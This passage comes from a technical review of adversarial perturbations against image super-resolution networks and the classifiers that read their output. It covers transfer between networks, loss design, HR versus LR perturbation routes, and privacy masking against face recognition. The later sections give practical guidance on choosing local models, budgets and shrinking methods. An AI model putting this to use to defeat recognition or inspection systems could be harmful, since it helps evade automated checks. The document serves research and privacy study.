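| CARN | 15.24 | 21.45 | 22.15 | 23.83 | 24.12 | 26.05 | **19.40** | 33.51 |
| EDSR-baseline | 15.15 | 21.23 | 22.29 | 23.65 | 24.44 | **19.19** | 26.82 | 33.62 |
| CARN-M | 16.27 | 23.49 | 26.77 | 27.20 | 27.34 | 28.20 | 28.20 | **26.66** |
| EDSR | 16.26 | 23.86 | 23.57 | 25.82 | **16.14** | 32.88 | 32.80 | 37.74 |
| RRDB | 15.86 | 23.77 | **14.59** | 25.31 | 25.55 | 33.09 | 32.91 | 38.11 |
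| 4PP-EUSR | 16.16 | **15.02** | 24.71 | 26.83 | 27.25 | 32.76 | 32.87 | 37.97 |
| ESRGAN | **9.57** | 24.28 | 24.46 | 28.59 | 28.64 | 33.11 | 33.30 | 36.56 |
| RCAN | 18.94 | 26.60 | 29.74 | **15.89** | 30.57 | 35.49 | 35.57 | 40.46 |

When EDSR is the target, a perturbation computed on EDSR itself brings its output down to 16.14 dB, a typical error of 40 grey levels. One computed on EDSR-baseline brings it down to 24.44 dB, or 15 levels, still plainly visible. One computed on RCAN brings it down only to 30.57 dB, or just under 8 levels, about where a person stops noticing. The same RCAN perturbation leaves CARN-M at 40.46 dB, an error of 2.4 levels. By the measure above, random noise would have done more harm to CARN-M.

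Transfer is common but far from certain. Of the 56 pairs of different networks, 38 fall below 30 dB. In 17 of the remaining 18 pairs, the target is one of the three smallest networks (EDSR-baseline, CARN or CARN-M).

Rajabi and colleagues mistakenly wrote in 2022 that the transfer of such images to other super-resolution networks was "undetermined", although they cited the paper that contains this table. The 2023 review *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* also overlooked these results, and Huang and colleagues wrongly stated in 2025 that nobody had investigated transfer for super-resolution. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to improve transfer before 2025.

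Transfer between two networks also depends on the direction. EDSR-baseline's perturbations bring EDSR to 24.44 dB, but EDSR's perturbations leave EDSR-baseline at 32.88 dB. The gap is larger between CARN and RCAN, where CARN's perturbations bring RCAN to 23.83 dB and RCAN's leave CARN at 35.57 dB. This is partly because EDSR-baseline and CARN are more robust targets and partly because they are better local models. Each column of the table keeps the target fixed, which separates the two effects. On EDSR-baseline, a perturbation from CARN reaches 26.05 dB, nearly 7 dB lower than one from EDSR, so the target's robustness alone doesn't explain EDSR's poor result.

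Excluding the target itself, the best local model is CARN for four of the eight targets and EDSR-baseline for the other four. RCAN is the worst for all seven other targets. Choi and colleagues suggest that RCAN recovers texture in its own peculiar way, and that perturbations which exploit this have little effect on other networks. Presumably a smaller and plainer network has fewer such peculiarities, so perturbations computed from its gradients exploit weaknesses that many networks share. Smallness helps only up to a point, since CARN-M, the smallest network, does well against the other small networks but is among the weaker choices against EDSR, RCAN and RRDB.

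Part of the advantage may arise because the perturbations made with CARN and EDSR-baseline used more of the eight levels allowed. In the 2021 study, Choi and colleagues found that the same budget can change the input by quite different amounts, depending on the network under attack, and the transfer table does not correct for this. The explanation does not matter to a perturber who cares only about staying within the budget. CARN is also far smaller than EDSR, so the better local model takes less computation to run.

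Correctly guessing the target's architecture does not guarantee the most damaging perturbation. RRDB and ESRGAN have identical structures, yet perturbations computed on CARN damage RRDB more than those computed on ESRGAN (22.15 dB against 24.46 dB). The table includes three pairs of related networks (RRDB and ESRGAN, EDSR and EDSR-baseline, and CARN and CARN-M). For five of these six networks, an unrelated network is a better local model than the related one.

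The score depends more on the target network than on the local model used to make the perturbation, and the perturber controls only the local model. Averaged over all the other local models, the score ranges from 16.3 dB when the target is ESRGAN to 36.9 dB when it is CARN-M. Averaged over all the other targets, it ranges only from 23.8 dB for perturbations made with CARN to 31.1 dB for those made with RCAN.

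A transfer score can mislead unless the target's own white-box result is given beside it, as ESRGAN shows. The weakest foreign perturbation against ESRGAN, computed on RCAN, gives 18.94 dB, which is lower than the strongest foreign perturbation gives against any other network. An experimenter who computed perturbations on RCAN and tried them only on ESRGAN would therefore report excellent transfer from the poorest local model of the eight. Yet RCAN's perturbation does only about a third of the damage to ESRGAN that ESRGAN's own does (29 grey levels against 85).

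Networks trained with a GAN generally seem to be fragile in this way. Choi and colleagues computed universal patterns, with a budget of 16 levels, on networks for all five tasks. Patterns from networks that turn horses into zebras or photographs into paintings damaged SRGAN, an older GAN-trained super-resolution network, as badly as patterns from other super-resolution networks did. An attack on such a target can therefore use a local model that does not enlarge images.

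It is less clear how far these results extend, because all eight networks are convolutional and enlarge by ×4, and at least EDSR, RCAN and CARN were trained on the same photo dataset, DIV2K. Shared training data may have helped the perturbations transfer, although those made on RCAN still transferred poorly to EDSR. For networks that take texture from a reference image, *RefSR-Adv* describes transfer between designs as still challenging, because the networks match and merge the reference in different ways.

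### A loss designed to transfer

Huang and colleagues set out to improve transfer among networks that enlarge to any size. To their basic loss, L_SI, which compares colours at sampled points, they add a term that compares each sampled point with a close neighbour, using only the perturbed image:

L_TR = ‖ g(X, P + Δ) − g(X, P) ‖₂

L = L_SI + β · L_TR

Here g(X, P) stands for the colours that the local model returns at the points P, and Δ is a set of random offsets, one per point, of at most 0.005 in each direction. The weight β is 2. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as is usual for such networks, the maximum offset is about a quarter of the width of one LR pixel in a 100-pixel image. Maximising L_TR favours abrupt changes of colour between points that are very close together, which amounts to adding fine grain.

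The reasoning is that every super-resolution network restores smooth areas easily but has trouble with edges and fine texture, the high-frequency part of an image. A perturbation that adds high-frequency content should therefore harm all of them, not only the local model. The 2021 study by Choi and colleagues lends this some support. They confined a white-box attack to either the highest or the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, and found that the super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high frequencies, while a deblurring network showed the opposite pattern.

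The new term's direct effect on the LR image is small, though. On B100 (the same 100 images as BSD100), high frequencies make up 32.03% of the clean LR images by Huang and colleagues' measure. The basic loss alone raises this to 34.63%, and adding L_TR raises it only slightly further, to 34.96%.

The gain in transfer is correspondingly modest. The next table gives results on B100 at ×4 for perturbations computed on LIIF. The last column instead gives results for the full loss computed on the target itself.

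| Target | Basic loss (dB) | With the transfer term (dB) | Computed on the target (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTE | 25.42 | 24.88 | 17.14 |
| CiaoSR | 23.73 | 23.20 | 12.35 |
| A-LIIF | 27.13 | 26.69 | 17.40 |
| LMF | 24.35 | 23.96 | 16.13 |

The full loss reaches 16.62 dB on LIIF itself, so the attack is more than 8 dB weaker on LTE, and the transfer term recovers 0.54 dB of that. A white-box attack on LTE is a fairer comparison, and the term closes between 6% and 7% of the gap to it. The term raises the typical error on LTE from 13.7 to 14.5 grey levels, compared with 35 for an attack that has access to LTE.

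The improvement is at least consistent. The five networks form 20 pairs of local model and target, and at ×4 the term helped in all of them, by 0.03 to 0.60 dB, with an average of a third of a decibel. The researchers chose β and the size of the offsets partly by measuring transfer from LIIF to LTE and CiaoSR, which may inflate those two results. But they did not use A-LIIF or LMF to make that choice, and the gains for transfer to them are only slightly smaller.

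Changing the local model can help as much as adding the transfer term. Perturbations computed on LMF with the basic loss alone bring LTE to 24.80 dB, slightly lower than those computed on LIIF with the transfer term. Against CiaoSR, replacing LIIF with LTE as the local model gains 1.1 dB, twice as much as adding the term. CiaoSR is the worst local model for every other target, much as RCAN was among the fixed-scale networks. Someone with limited time would do better to compare a few local models than to refine the loss on one.

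Two methods that improve transfer between classifiers, DIM and ILA, did worse than the full loss. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image in each round, and ILA exaggerates a perturbation's effect on a network's intermediate layers. When the perturbations were computed on LTE and tested on LIIF at ×4, DIM left the output at 34.27 dB and ILA at 31.54 dB, compared with 25.17 dB for the full loss. DIM barely worked even when it was both computed and tested on LIIF (33.14 dB). A likely reason is that resizing a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label but does change almost every pixel of its enlargement. The comparison is little evidence of the transfer term's value, however, because the basic loss alone already reached 25.36 dB.

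Not knowing the operator's scale factor is less of a problem. Perturbations made with LIIF left LTE's output between 24.88 and 26.69 dB at every scale reported, from ×2 to ×30.

All five networks belong to the LIIF design family and differ mainly in how they look up colours by coordinate. This may be why every pair of them shows some visible damage at ×4, whereas RCAN's perturbations failed almost completely on CARN-M. The perturbed LR image is an ordinary picture that could go into any network, including a fixed-scale one, but Huang and colleagues tested it only within the LIIF family. Whether it would damage the output of EDSR or a transformer is unknown.

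### Why a spoiled picture can keep its label

An attacker who wants a wrong label must do more than damage the enlarged image. Huang and colleagues measured average drops in accuracy for reading text, detecting faces and reading house numbers. Their separate results for easy, medium and hard images of text and faces show a difference between the tasks that is not visible in the averages.

| Test | Clean enlargement | Perturbed enlargement | Share of accuracy kept |
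|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 60.0% | 28.1% | 47% |
| Text, medium | 37.6% | 24.7% | 66% |
| Text, hard | 29.3% | 26.2% | 89% |
| Faces, easy | 91.83% | 29.41% | 32% |
| Faces, medium | 85.66% | 20.86% | 24% |
| Faces, hard | 53.53% | 9.71% | 18% |

The attack harmed the text recognizer most on the clearest images, while it harmed the face detector proportionally most on the hardest ones. The same kind of image damage can therefore affect downstream models quite differently, and the effect can't be predicted from PSNR.

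These experiments did not test transfer either, since the study names LIIF as the enlarging network for text and mentions no separate local model for any of the three tasks. On photographs, an attack computed on LIIF itself lowers its ×4 output to about 17 dB, while perturbations from the other four networks leave it at 25 to 27 dB. On text, a recognition model kept three fifths of its accuracy even when the attack used LIIF, so it would presumably keep more under a transferred attack.

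The amount of damage to the enlarged image does not determine whether it is misclassified, because the classifier's loss depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Let d be the change in the enlarged image and g the gradient of the classifier's loss for that image. For small changes, the loss rises by about g · d, the sum of the products of their entries. This sum is largest, at ‖g‖‖d‖, when d points in the direction of g. If d's direction is unrelated to g, the typical size of the sum is only ‖g‖‖d‖/√n, where n is the number of pixel values, and the loss is as likely to fall as to rise. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. A change aimed at the classifier can therefore be nearly 400 times smaller than an unrelated one and have the same effect on the loss.

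An attack on super-resolution alone maximises the length of d and ignores its direction relative to g. The calculation exaggerates this disadvantage, because ripples of 36 grey levels are neither small nor random. They can cover the strokes of a letter or the outline of a face, as the falls in accuracy show. But the calculation does explain how a classifier can tolerate a lot of damage from an attack that did not target it.

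Some direct evidence suggests that image-processing networks and classifiers have different weak directions. Choi and colleagues applied universal patterns computed on image-processing networks directly to classifiers, and vice versa. In most cases, transfer was weaker than between two networks of the same kind. One exception was a pattern from a denoising network, which fooled the classifier MobileNetV2 almost half the time. Patterns from image-processing networks also look granular, while those from classifiers have thicker, bolder textures. The researchers attribute this difference to the classifiers' pooling layers, which average out fine grain by merging neighbouring pixels.

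Images can also lose a lot of quality and keep their labels when the super-resolution network is trained to preserve those labels. In their 20-class experiment, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues altered the super-resolution network rather than the input images. The average PSNR of SwinIR's output against the HR originals fell from 26.05 to 20.57 dB, but the classifier still labelled 85.4% of the images outside the targeted class correctly, compared with 90.3% before. Because the training rewarded correct labels for those images, this result doesn't show that classification usually survives such damage.

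Rajabi and colleagues had expected that degrading the enlargement would probably not be enough to defeat recognition. The results for text support this better than those for faces. Their own perturbations, which they computed on a classifier without any super-resolution network, defeated recognition while degrading the enlargement very little. In one test, the enlargements stayed at 31.69 dB, close enough to the clean ones to count as identical under the 30 dB rule, yet two large classifiers each misclassified more than 91% of them.

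## Misleading the classifier without modelling the super-resolution network

Rajabi and colleagues produced those nearly intact but mislabelled enlargements using only a local classifier, without computing gradients through any super-resolution network. The method needs little computation and, on their evidence, works very well, though it is much less clear why.

### Two routes to a perturbed LR image

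An owner who still has the HR original can perturb that and let the shrinking carry the perturbation into the LR image. This HR route has three steps:

1. Compute a perturbation on the HR image with a local classifier that reads images of that size, and add it to the image.
2. Shrink the perturbed image by block averaging. For a scale factor s, this replaces every square of s×s pixels with a single pixel of their mean value.
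3. Share the resulting LR image.

The LR route needs only the small image:

1. Shrink a set of labelled training pictures to the size of that image, and train a small classifier on them.
2. Compute a perturbation on the LR image with this classifier, and add it.
3. Share the perturbed LR image.

The HR route relies on the super-resolution network to restore the perturbation along with the rest of the HR picture. A classifier that mislabels the perturbed HR picture should then mislabel the network's enlarged picture too.

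No such argument applies to the LR route. There is no perturbed HR image for the network to restore, and a classifier that takes 56×56 images may not have the same weaknesses as one that takes 224×224 images. Rajabi and colleagues call this route exploratory and list why it works as an open question.

### What block averaging keeps

The argument for the HR route has a gap. Suppose the sign method moves every HR pixel value up or down by eight grey levels, and the owner then shrinks the image by a factor of two. Each block of four changes becomes one change:

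| Changes in a 2×2 block (top row / bottom row) | Change in the LR pixel |
|---|---|
| +8, +8 / +8, +8 | +8 |
| +8, +8 / +8, −8 | +4 |
| +8, +8 / −8, −8 | 0 |
| +8, −8 / −8, +8 | 0 |

The checkerboard in the last row turns four pixels of brightness 100 into 108, 92, 92 and 108, whose mean is still 100. The LR pixel is therefore the same as in the clean image, so the super-resolution network cannot restore the perturbation. Downsampling keeps only the average change across each block. When the signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, the typical remaining change is the budget divided by s. For a budget of eight levels, that is four levels at ×2, two at ×4 and one at ×8. Neighbouring gradients are not independent, so an actual perturbation may keep more or less than this.

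A perturber can avoid losing part of the perturbation to averaging by placing the averaging step before the local classifier when computing the gradient. All pixels in a block then affect the average equally, so they have the same gradient and the sign method moves them together. The full budget reaches the LR image. However, the local classifier now takes small images as input, and the result is the same as perturbing the LR image directly.

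The operator's network may also have been trained to reverse a different kind of shrinking from block averaging. Sun and Chen (2019), in *Learned Image Downscaling for Upscaling using Content Adaptive Resampler*, train CAR's enlarging network together with a shrinking network. At ×4, the shrinking network combines 144 sampling points for each LR pixel and adjusts their weights and positions to the content of the picture, whereas block averaging combines 16 pixels with equal weights. CAR therefore enlarges block-averaged images without having been trained on any, which weakens the expectation that it will restore the HR picture faithfully.

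### The test for survivability

Survivability sets two conditions for the enlargement of a perturbed LR image: it must fool the target classifier, and it must still look to a person like its true class. Rajabi and colleagues measure the first condition with the fooling rate, and the second with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS instead of human observers. For the second condition they make three comparisons, where I is the HR original, δ the perturbation, T the shrinking step and hr the super-resolution network:

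- **Baseline:** I against hr(T(I)). This measures how well the network restores a clean image.
- **Visual similarity:** I + δ against hr(T(I + δ)). This measures how well it restores a perturbed one.
- **Noise-adjusted similarity:** hr(T(I)) + δ against hr(T(I + δ)). Here δ goes on top of the clean enlargement, so that both pictures contain the network's ordinary errors.

The two comparisons that involve δ measure whether the recovered perturbation matches the one the owner made, and are only indirect evidence that a person would still recognise the subject. The LR route has no perturbed HR picture, so the reference is the clean enlargement.

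The scale factors and test images depended on what each super-resolution network could handle. CAR and RCAN enlarge by ×2, ×4 and ×8, SPSR by ×4 only, and DeepFace, which specialises in faces, by ×4 and ×8. Attacks on faces from FaceScrub and CelebA targeted Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, while those on ImageNet photographs targeted ResNet101 and ResNet152, two large convolutional classifiers with 1,000 classes.

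### The HR route on faces

The face experiments used the universal ensemble perturbation, a single pattern that an owner can add to many photographs. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), from the same group, introduced it in an earlier paper, *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*. To compute it, they trained three small local classifiers to tell ten celebrities apart, using 150 to 200 pictures of each. Two of the classifiers take faces at 224×224 pixels. The third takes them at half that width, through a layer that averages 2×2 squares, because an operator might shrink a picture to weaken the perturbation.

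An optimiser then looks for the pattern δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · f

where ‖δ‖₂ is the overall size of the pattern. The term f is meant to fall as the classifiers become more confident in a wrong person, and it is a sum over 200 pictures and all three classifiers. (The published formula for f subtracts the true person's probability from the strongest rival's. Minimising that would reward correct answers, so anyone implementing the method should swap the two.) A search over the weight c finds the smallest pattern that fools all three classifiers at once on 70% of the pictures. The whole process took 13 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

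The pattern is not simply added to the pixel values:

x′ = ½ · tanh( arctanh(2x − 1) + β·δ ) + ½

The arctanh function stretches the pixel scale so that pure black and pure white are infinitely far away, so adding the pattern can never push a value out of range. An owner who has kept δ can later subtract it and recover the photograph almost exactly. The factor β sets the pattern's strength. If β·δ is 0.3, a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) rises by 37 grey levels, but a nearly white one (x = 0.95) rises by fewer than six. Because no single limit applies to all pixels, β cannot be compared with a budget ε.

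This is a strong, visible perturbation. In the 2021 tests, without super-resolution, a β of 3 reduced Clarifai's recognition rate from 87.25% to less than 6%. A year later, Rajabi and colleagues used the same β on 1,000 FaceScrub portraits, all of which Clarifai recognised in their original form. They shrank the perturbed portraits by block averaging, then enlarged them. The last column below gives the fall as a share of the clean score.

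| Network | Recognised, clean | Recognised, perturbed | Recognition lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR ×2 | 87.44% | 1.72% | 98.0% |
| CAR ×4 | 86.16% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| RCAN ×2 | 71.74% | 1.61% | 97.8% |
| RCAN ×4 | 33.05% | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| SPSR ×4 | 69.25% | 0.129% | 99.8% |
| DeepFace ×4 | 71.82% | 1.66% | 97.7% |

Recognition nearly vanished with every network. The CAR ×4 result is the more persuasive of the two extremes, because most faces were recognisable before the perturbation and almost none were afterwards. With RCAN ×4 the fooling rate is 99.6%, but Clarifai already failed on 66.95% of the clean enlargements, so the perturbation accounts for at most 33 percentage points of it. The faces that remained may also have been close to failing anyway. (Several of the percentages, such as 0.129%, can't be shares of exactly 1,000 portraits, so some of the tests evidently covered a different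 number.)

The pattern hid the person's identity but did not stop software from detecting a face. Clarifai still detected a face in at least 99.6% of the perturbed enlargements, and for RCAN ×4 the detection rate rose from 88.73% to 100%.

At ×8, where Clarifai had recognised all the CelebA portraits that DeepFace enlarged from clean images, it recognised none of the perturbed ones. The fooling rate was 100%, but the pictures did not meet the second condition for survivability:

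| Comparison at ×8 | PSNR (dB) | Typical error (grey levels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.69 | 13 | 0.183 |
| Visual similarity | 18.76 | 29 | 0.363 |
| Noise-adjusted similarity | 19.72 | 26 | 0.320 |

Rajabi and colleagues describe the perturbed values as close to the baseline, but the typical error is at least twice as large. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the perturbed enlargements do not look like the originals. This doesn't matter for privacy, but it does matter for explaining why the recogniser failed. Under the rationale for the HR route, the recogniser should fail on a faithful copy of the perturbed HR picture. DeepFace restored the clean faces well but the perturbed ones badly, so the recogniser was failing on a distorted face instead. The rationale fits better at ×2, where the LPIPS distance between CAR's output and the perturbed original was below 0.15 for more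 than three quarters of the portraits.

The face results also don't show that any perturbation computed on a classifier would work as well. The third local classifier had led the optimiser towards patterns that survive 2×2 averaging, so this perturbation took downscaling into account, though not super-resolution.

### The LR route on photographs

For the LR route, Rajabi and colleagues trained VGG-11, an eleven-layer classifier, on 56×56-pixel images from ten ImageNet classes. They chose the ten classes whose images are least sensitive to noise and so hardest to make a classifier mislabel. CAR ×4 enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels, and ResNet101 classified them. All 300 test images were ones that ResNet101 labelled correctly when they were enlarged without a perturbation. The baseline error rate was therefore zero, which avoids the problem with the RCAN figures for faces.

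The perturbations in the next table come from a single step of the sign method. PSNR and LPIPS compare the perturbed enlargement with the clean one.

| ε | Budget (grey levels) | Fooling rate | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 88.8% | 30.34 | 0.145 |
| 0.015 | 3.8 | 90.0% | 27.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 92.8% | 25.02 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 95.8% | 21.83 | 0.42 |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 99.4% | 19.57 | 0.48 |
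| 0.05 | 12.8 | 99.7% | 17.85 | 0.52 |

The smallest budget produces most of the effect, and five times as much perturbation adds only 11 percentage points. The damage to the picture grows much faster. At ε = 0.01 the enlargement just passes the 30 dB rule of thumb, with a typical error of eight grey levels. At ε = 0.03 the error is 21 levels and plainly visible. Rajabi and colleagues quote the 95.8% in their abstract, but the 88.8% at ε = 0.01 is better evidence of survivability, because the enlargement still looks much like the clean one only at that budget. At every budget, CAR's output differed from the clean enlargement by about three times as much as its input differed from the clean LR image, even though the perturbation was not aimed at CAR.

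Rajabi and colleagues had more success with a universal pattern, which they computed on the same VGG-11 using the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and a nominal budget of 0.03. The pattern fooled VGG-11 on 80.1% of images. After CAR enlarged the perturbed images, it fooled ResNet101 on 92.4% and ResNet152 on 91.8%. The reported PSNR of 43.48 dB between clean and perturbed LR images corresponds to a typical change of only 1.7 grey levels, well below the budget. The enlargements differed by 6.6 levels. Compared with the sign method at ε = 0.01, the universal pattern changed the small image less, damaged the enlargement less and fooled ResNet101 more often.

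These figures are surprisingly high compared with results from ordinary classification without super-resolution. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for patterns computed on VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-11, with a budget of ten grey levels. Patterns made with the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed ResNet152's answer on 30.48% of images when computed from 10,000 training pictures, and on 12.77% when computed from 500. The paper's own method did best in the comparison, with 55.75% and 41.57%. Rajabi and colleagues reached 91.8% with a smaller local model that had only ten classes.

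The pattern worked better on two unknown classifiers than on the one used to compute it, which is also odd. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues with 10,000 training pictures, every pattern worked best on the network used to compute it.

Shared training data may explain part of the gap, because VGG-11 was trained on pictures that the ResNets had also trained on. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* helps to estimate how much this matters. It reports attacks on ImageNet classifiers using local models trained on part of a collection of about two million web pictures, and then using local models that shared the targets' training data and 1,000 classes. Compared with 25-class models trained on the web pictures, the shared data and classes raised the loss of accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group of local models. That advantage is too small to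 explain the whole gap between 30% and 92%.

Amplification by CAR does not seem sufficient either. A typical error in the enlarged picture is 6.6 levels, still less than the ten that Zhang and colleagues allowed.

A more likely factor is that small changes could easily make the classifier mislabel the enlarged pictures. In a related experiment, Rajabi and colleagues found that ResNet101 recognised only 39% of clean CAR ×4 enlargements, although it had labelled all the HR originals correctly. Many of the enlargements it did recognise are probably near the decision boundary, and a small perturbation in almost any direction might be enough to change their label. A test with random noise of the same size would show whether this is the case, but they did not report one. If closeness to the boundary is the main cause, an operator with a better super-resolution network would be harder to fool, which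 is the opposite of what the rationale for the HR route implies.

The LR perturbation reaches the classifier because a super-resolution network that restores images faithfully must produce output whose block averages roughly match the LR image. Otherwise, the enlargement would have the wrong brightness and colour. A change to an LR pixel must therefore reappear in the corresponding patch of the enlargement, whatever fine detail the network adds there. It is harder to explain why patches that mislead a ten-class network at 56×56 pixels should also mislead a 1,000-class network at 224×224.

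### Choosing a route, a local model, a budget and a shrinking method

A perturber who has only the LR image must take the LR route. The published results also favour that route for an owner who has the HR original. When Rajabi and colleagues took the HR route on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.03, CAR ×4 and the sign method, they fooled ResNet101 on 58.7% of images, even though they had computed the perturbation on ResNet101 itself. The LR route reached 95.8% with an unrelated local model. The comparison is rough, because the images differed and the LR test covered only ten classes. But averaging weakens a perturbation made on the HR image. If the signs are independent, a budget of 7.7 levels on the HR image leaves about two levels on the LR image. The LR route also takes less computation, since a 56×56 image has a sixteenth of the pixels of a 224×224 one. The HR route makes most sense with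 a pattern that already allows for shrinking, as the universal ensemble perturbation does.

The local model can be small, but a single network with ten classes is probably not the best choice. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, perturbations computed on a single two-class model reduced the targets' accuracy by an average of 20.51 percentage points. Using three models together reduced it by 33.63 points with two classes, 40.33 with 14 and 53.89 with 25. More classes generally helped, although one group of four networks did slightly better with 14 classes than with 25. The likely reason for the general trend is that a classifier with few classes can rely on superficial cues, and a perturbation that disrupts those cues has little effect on a network that uses others.

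A perturber with few pictures and one local model can fool other models more often by varying the local model during training. To update a universal pattern, Zhang and colleagues first adjust the local model's weights slightly, and then the training pictures, so that the model classifies those pictures as confidently as possible. They then strengthen the pattern against the adjusted model and pictures. With 500 pictures and VGG-19 as the local model, this raised the fooling rate on ResNet152 from 19.79% for ordinary training to 41.57%. With 10,000 pictures the gain was smaller, from 45.43% to 55.75%. On VGG-16, a similar network, the method took about five times as long as ordinary training. Nobody has reported trying it on a pipeline that includes super-resolution.

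The operator can estimate a universal pattern, unlike a perturbation made for a single image, by taking the median of each pixel across many photographs that carry it. The faces blur together and the pattern stands out. Blending the inverse of this median into a photograph cancels much of the pattern. In the 2021 tests by Rajabi and colleagues, ten photographs with the same pattern were enough to bring Clarifai's recognition rate back to 70%. Their alternative, which needs no local model, gives each photograph its own overlay, made by cutting a few other pictures into blocks and shuffling the blocks with a secret key. Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of the faces when the blocks were small and the original contributed 45% or less of the mixture. However, the overlay is conspicuous, and the 2022 experiments did not include it. Averaging at ×4 would reduce each block of 8×8 pixels to 2×2,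 so at least the overlay's coarse structure should remain in the LR image.

The budget depends on who will look at the enlargement. A saboteur who wants the enlargement to pass inspection has little reason to go beyond ε = 0.01 in the LR route. An owner who doesn't care how the operator's copy looks can go higher, limited only by the appearance of the shared image. At ε = 0.03, the LPIPS distance between clean and perturbed LR images was only 0.039. In the LR route, ε = 0.01 is about 2.6 grey levels, which is large enough to survive rounding to whole levels in the saved file. In the HR route at ×4, the same budget would leave an average change of around 0.6 of a level, which rounding would erase in many pixels and enlarge to a full level in others.

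An owner also controls how the image is shrunk, but there is almost no direct evidence about the effect of this choice. Rajabi and colleagues used only block averaging and left other methods as an open question. The choice clearly affects what a network can restore. Sun and Chen shrank pictures by five methods and trained a separate copy of EDSR to enlarge the output of each. On the Set5 pictures at ×4, the PSNR between the enlargements and the HR originals was 33.88 dB for CAR's learned method, 32.35 dB for bicubic shrinking and 25.65 dB for a method that optimises structural similarity. The last figure may be low partly because of slight shifts in position, which reduce PSNR without making a face harder to recognise.

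In the HR route, a shrinking method that preserves more detail should carry more of the perturbation into the LR image, but it also gives the operator more facial detail. In the LR route, the owner adds the perturbation after shrinking, so shrinking removes none of it, and the owner can choose a shrinking method that super-resolution networks reverse poorly.

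## Comparing the real setting with the ideal one

Rajabi and colleagues compared the real setting, where the perturber cannot directly change the super-resolution network's output, with an ideal one, where the perturber can add the perturbation directly to the enlarged image. They concluded that this extra access brings no benefit. Their results support that conclusion for one super-resolution network, CAR, but hardly for the other, RCAN. The perturber in the ideal setting was also weaker than the word "ideal" suggests.

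### The two settings as formulas

Let x be the HR original, δ the perturbation and SR the super-resolution network. In the real setting, the classifier reads

SR(shrink(x + δ))

In the ideal setting, it reads

SR(shrink(x)) + δ

Both formulas use the same δ. In the real setting, the owner adds δ to the HR image, shrinks the result by block averaging and shares it. In the ideal setting, the owner shares a clean LR image, and δ is added to the enlarged image just before classification. This would require control of the operator's computer, but the hypothetical is useful because neither shrinking nor enlarging can alter δ before classification.

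The two settings would give identical pictures if shrinking and enlarging returned δ unchanged. If plain interpolation replaced the network, the real formula would split into SR(shrink(x)) + SR(shrink(δ)), and the classifier would receive the clean enlargement plus a blurred δ. A neural network does not split sums this way, so it can weaken the perturbation, strengthen it or turn it into something else, depending on the picture.

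### What the comparison found

Rajabi and colleagues computed δ on ResNet101 with a single step of the sign method, at five budgets. They started from 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet101 labelled correctly and kept those it still labelled correctly after they were shrunk and enlarged without δ. They dropped two super-resolution networks, SPSR ×4 and RCAN ×4, because ResNet101 could not classify their clean enlargements. For the remaining networks, they measured the fooling rate on ResNet101 ("white-box") and on ResNet152, a deeper ResNet not used to compute δ ("black-box").

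| Network | ε | ResNet101, real | ResNet101, ideal | ResNet152, real | ResNet152, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR ×4 | 0.01 | 28.31% | 19.76% | 29.2% | 24.78% |
| CAR ×4 | 0.02 | 42.3% | 26.54% | 43.95% | 26.55% |
| CAR ×4 | 0.03 | 58.7% | 28.61% | 56.63% | 28.02% |
| CAR ×4 | 0.04 | 69.32% | 31.56% | 66.37% | 29.45% |
| CAR ×4 | 0.05 | 76.7% | 37.46% | 75.51% | 31.27% |
| CAR ×2 | 0.01 | 38.32% | 23.96% | 27.86% | 16.9% |
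| CAR ×2 | 0.02 | 52.43% | 38.81% | 39.05% | 23.96% |
| CAR ×2 | 0.03 | 59.97% | 47.32% | 50.85% | 28.47% |
| CAR ×2 | 0.04 | 64.84% | 52.92% | 57.29% | 35.89% |
| CAR ×2 | 0.05 | 69.09% | 57.42% | 64.72% | 41.24% |
| RCAN ×2 | 0.01 | 55.03% | 55.87% | 50.33% | 48.82% |
| RCAN ×2 | 0.02 | 68.79% | 71.14% | 66.78% | 66.61% |
| RCAN ×2 | 0.03 | 57.88% | 62.08% | 57.05% | 56.71% |
| RCAN ×2 | 0.04 | 70.80% | 69.46% | 68.28% | 66.94% |
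| RCAN ×2 | 0.05 | 77.18% | 77.34% | 77.68% | 77.18% |

With CAR, the real setting does better than the ideal one in all 20 comparisons, and its lead on ResNet152 at ×4 grows from 4 percentage points at the smallest budget to 44 at the largest. With RCAN, however, the real setting leads by at most 1.5 points on ResNet152, and the ideal setting does better on ResNet101 at four of the five budgets. The general claim that access to the network's output does not help therefore depends on the CAR results.

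The percentages also indicate roughly how many images they are based on. Almost all the CAR ×4 percentages match whole numbers of images out of 339, the CAR ×2 percentages match whole numbers out of 822, and the RCAN percentages match whole numbers out of 596. If the RCAN total is 596, the real setting's five leads with RCAN on ResNet152 amount to 9, 1, 2, 8 and 3 images. The three totals are smaller than the selection rule implies. ResNet101 recognised 39%, 86% and 69.9% of the clean enlargements, which should have left about 390, 860 and 699 images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

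Each network also has its own set of surviving pictures, so the CAR and RCAN rows are not directly comparable.

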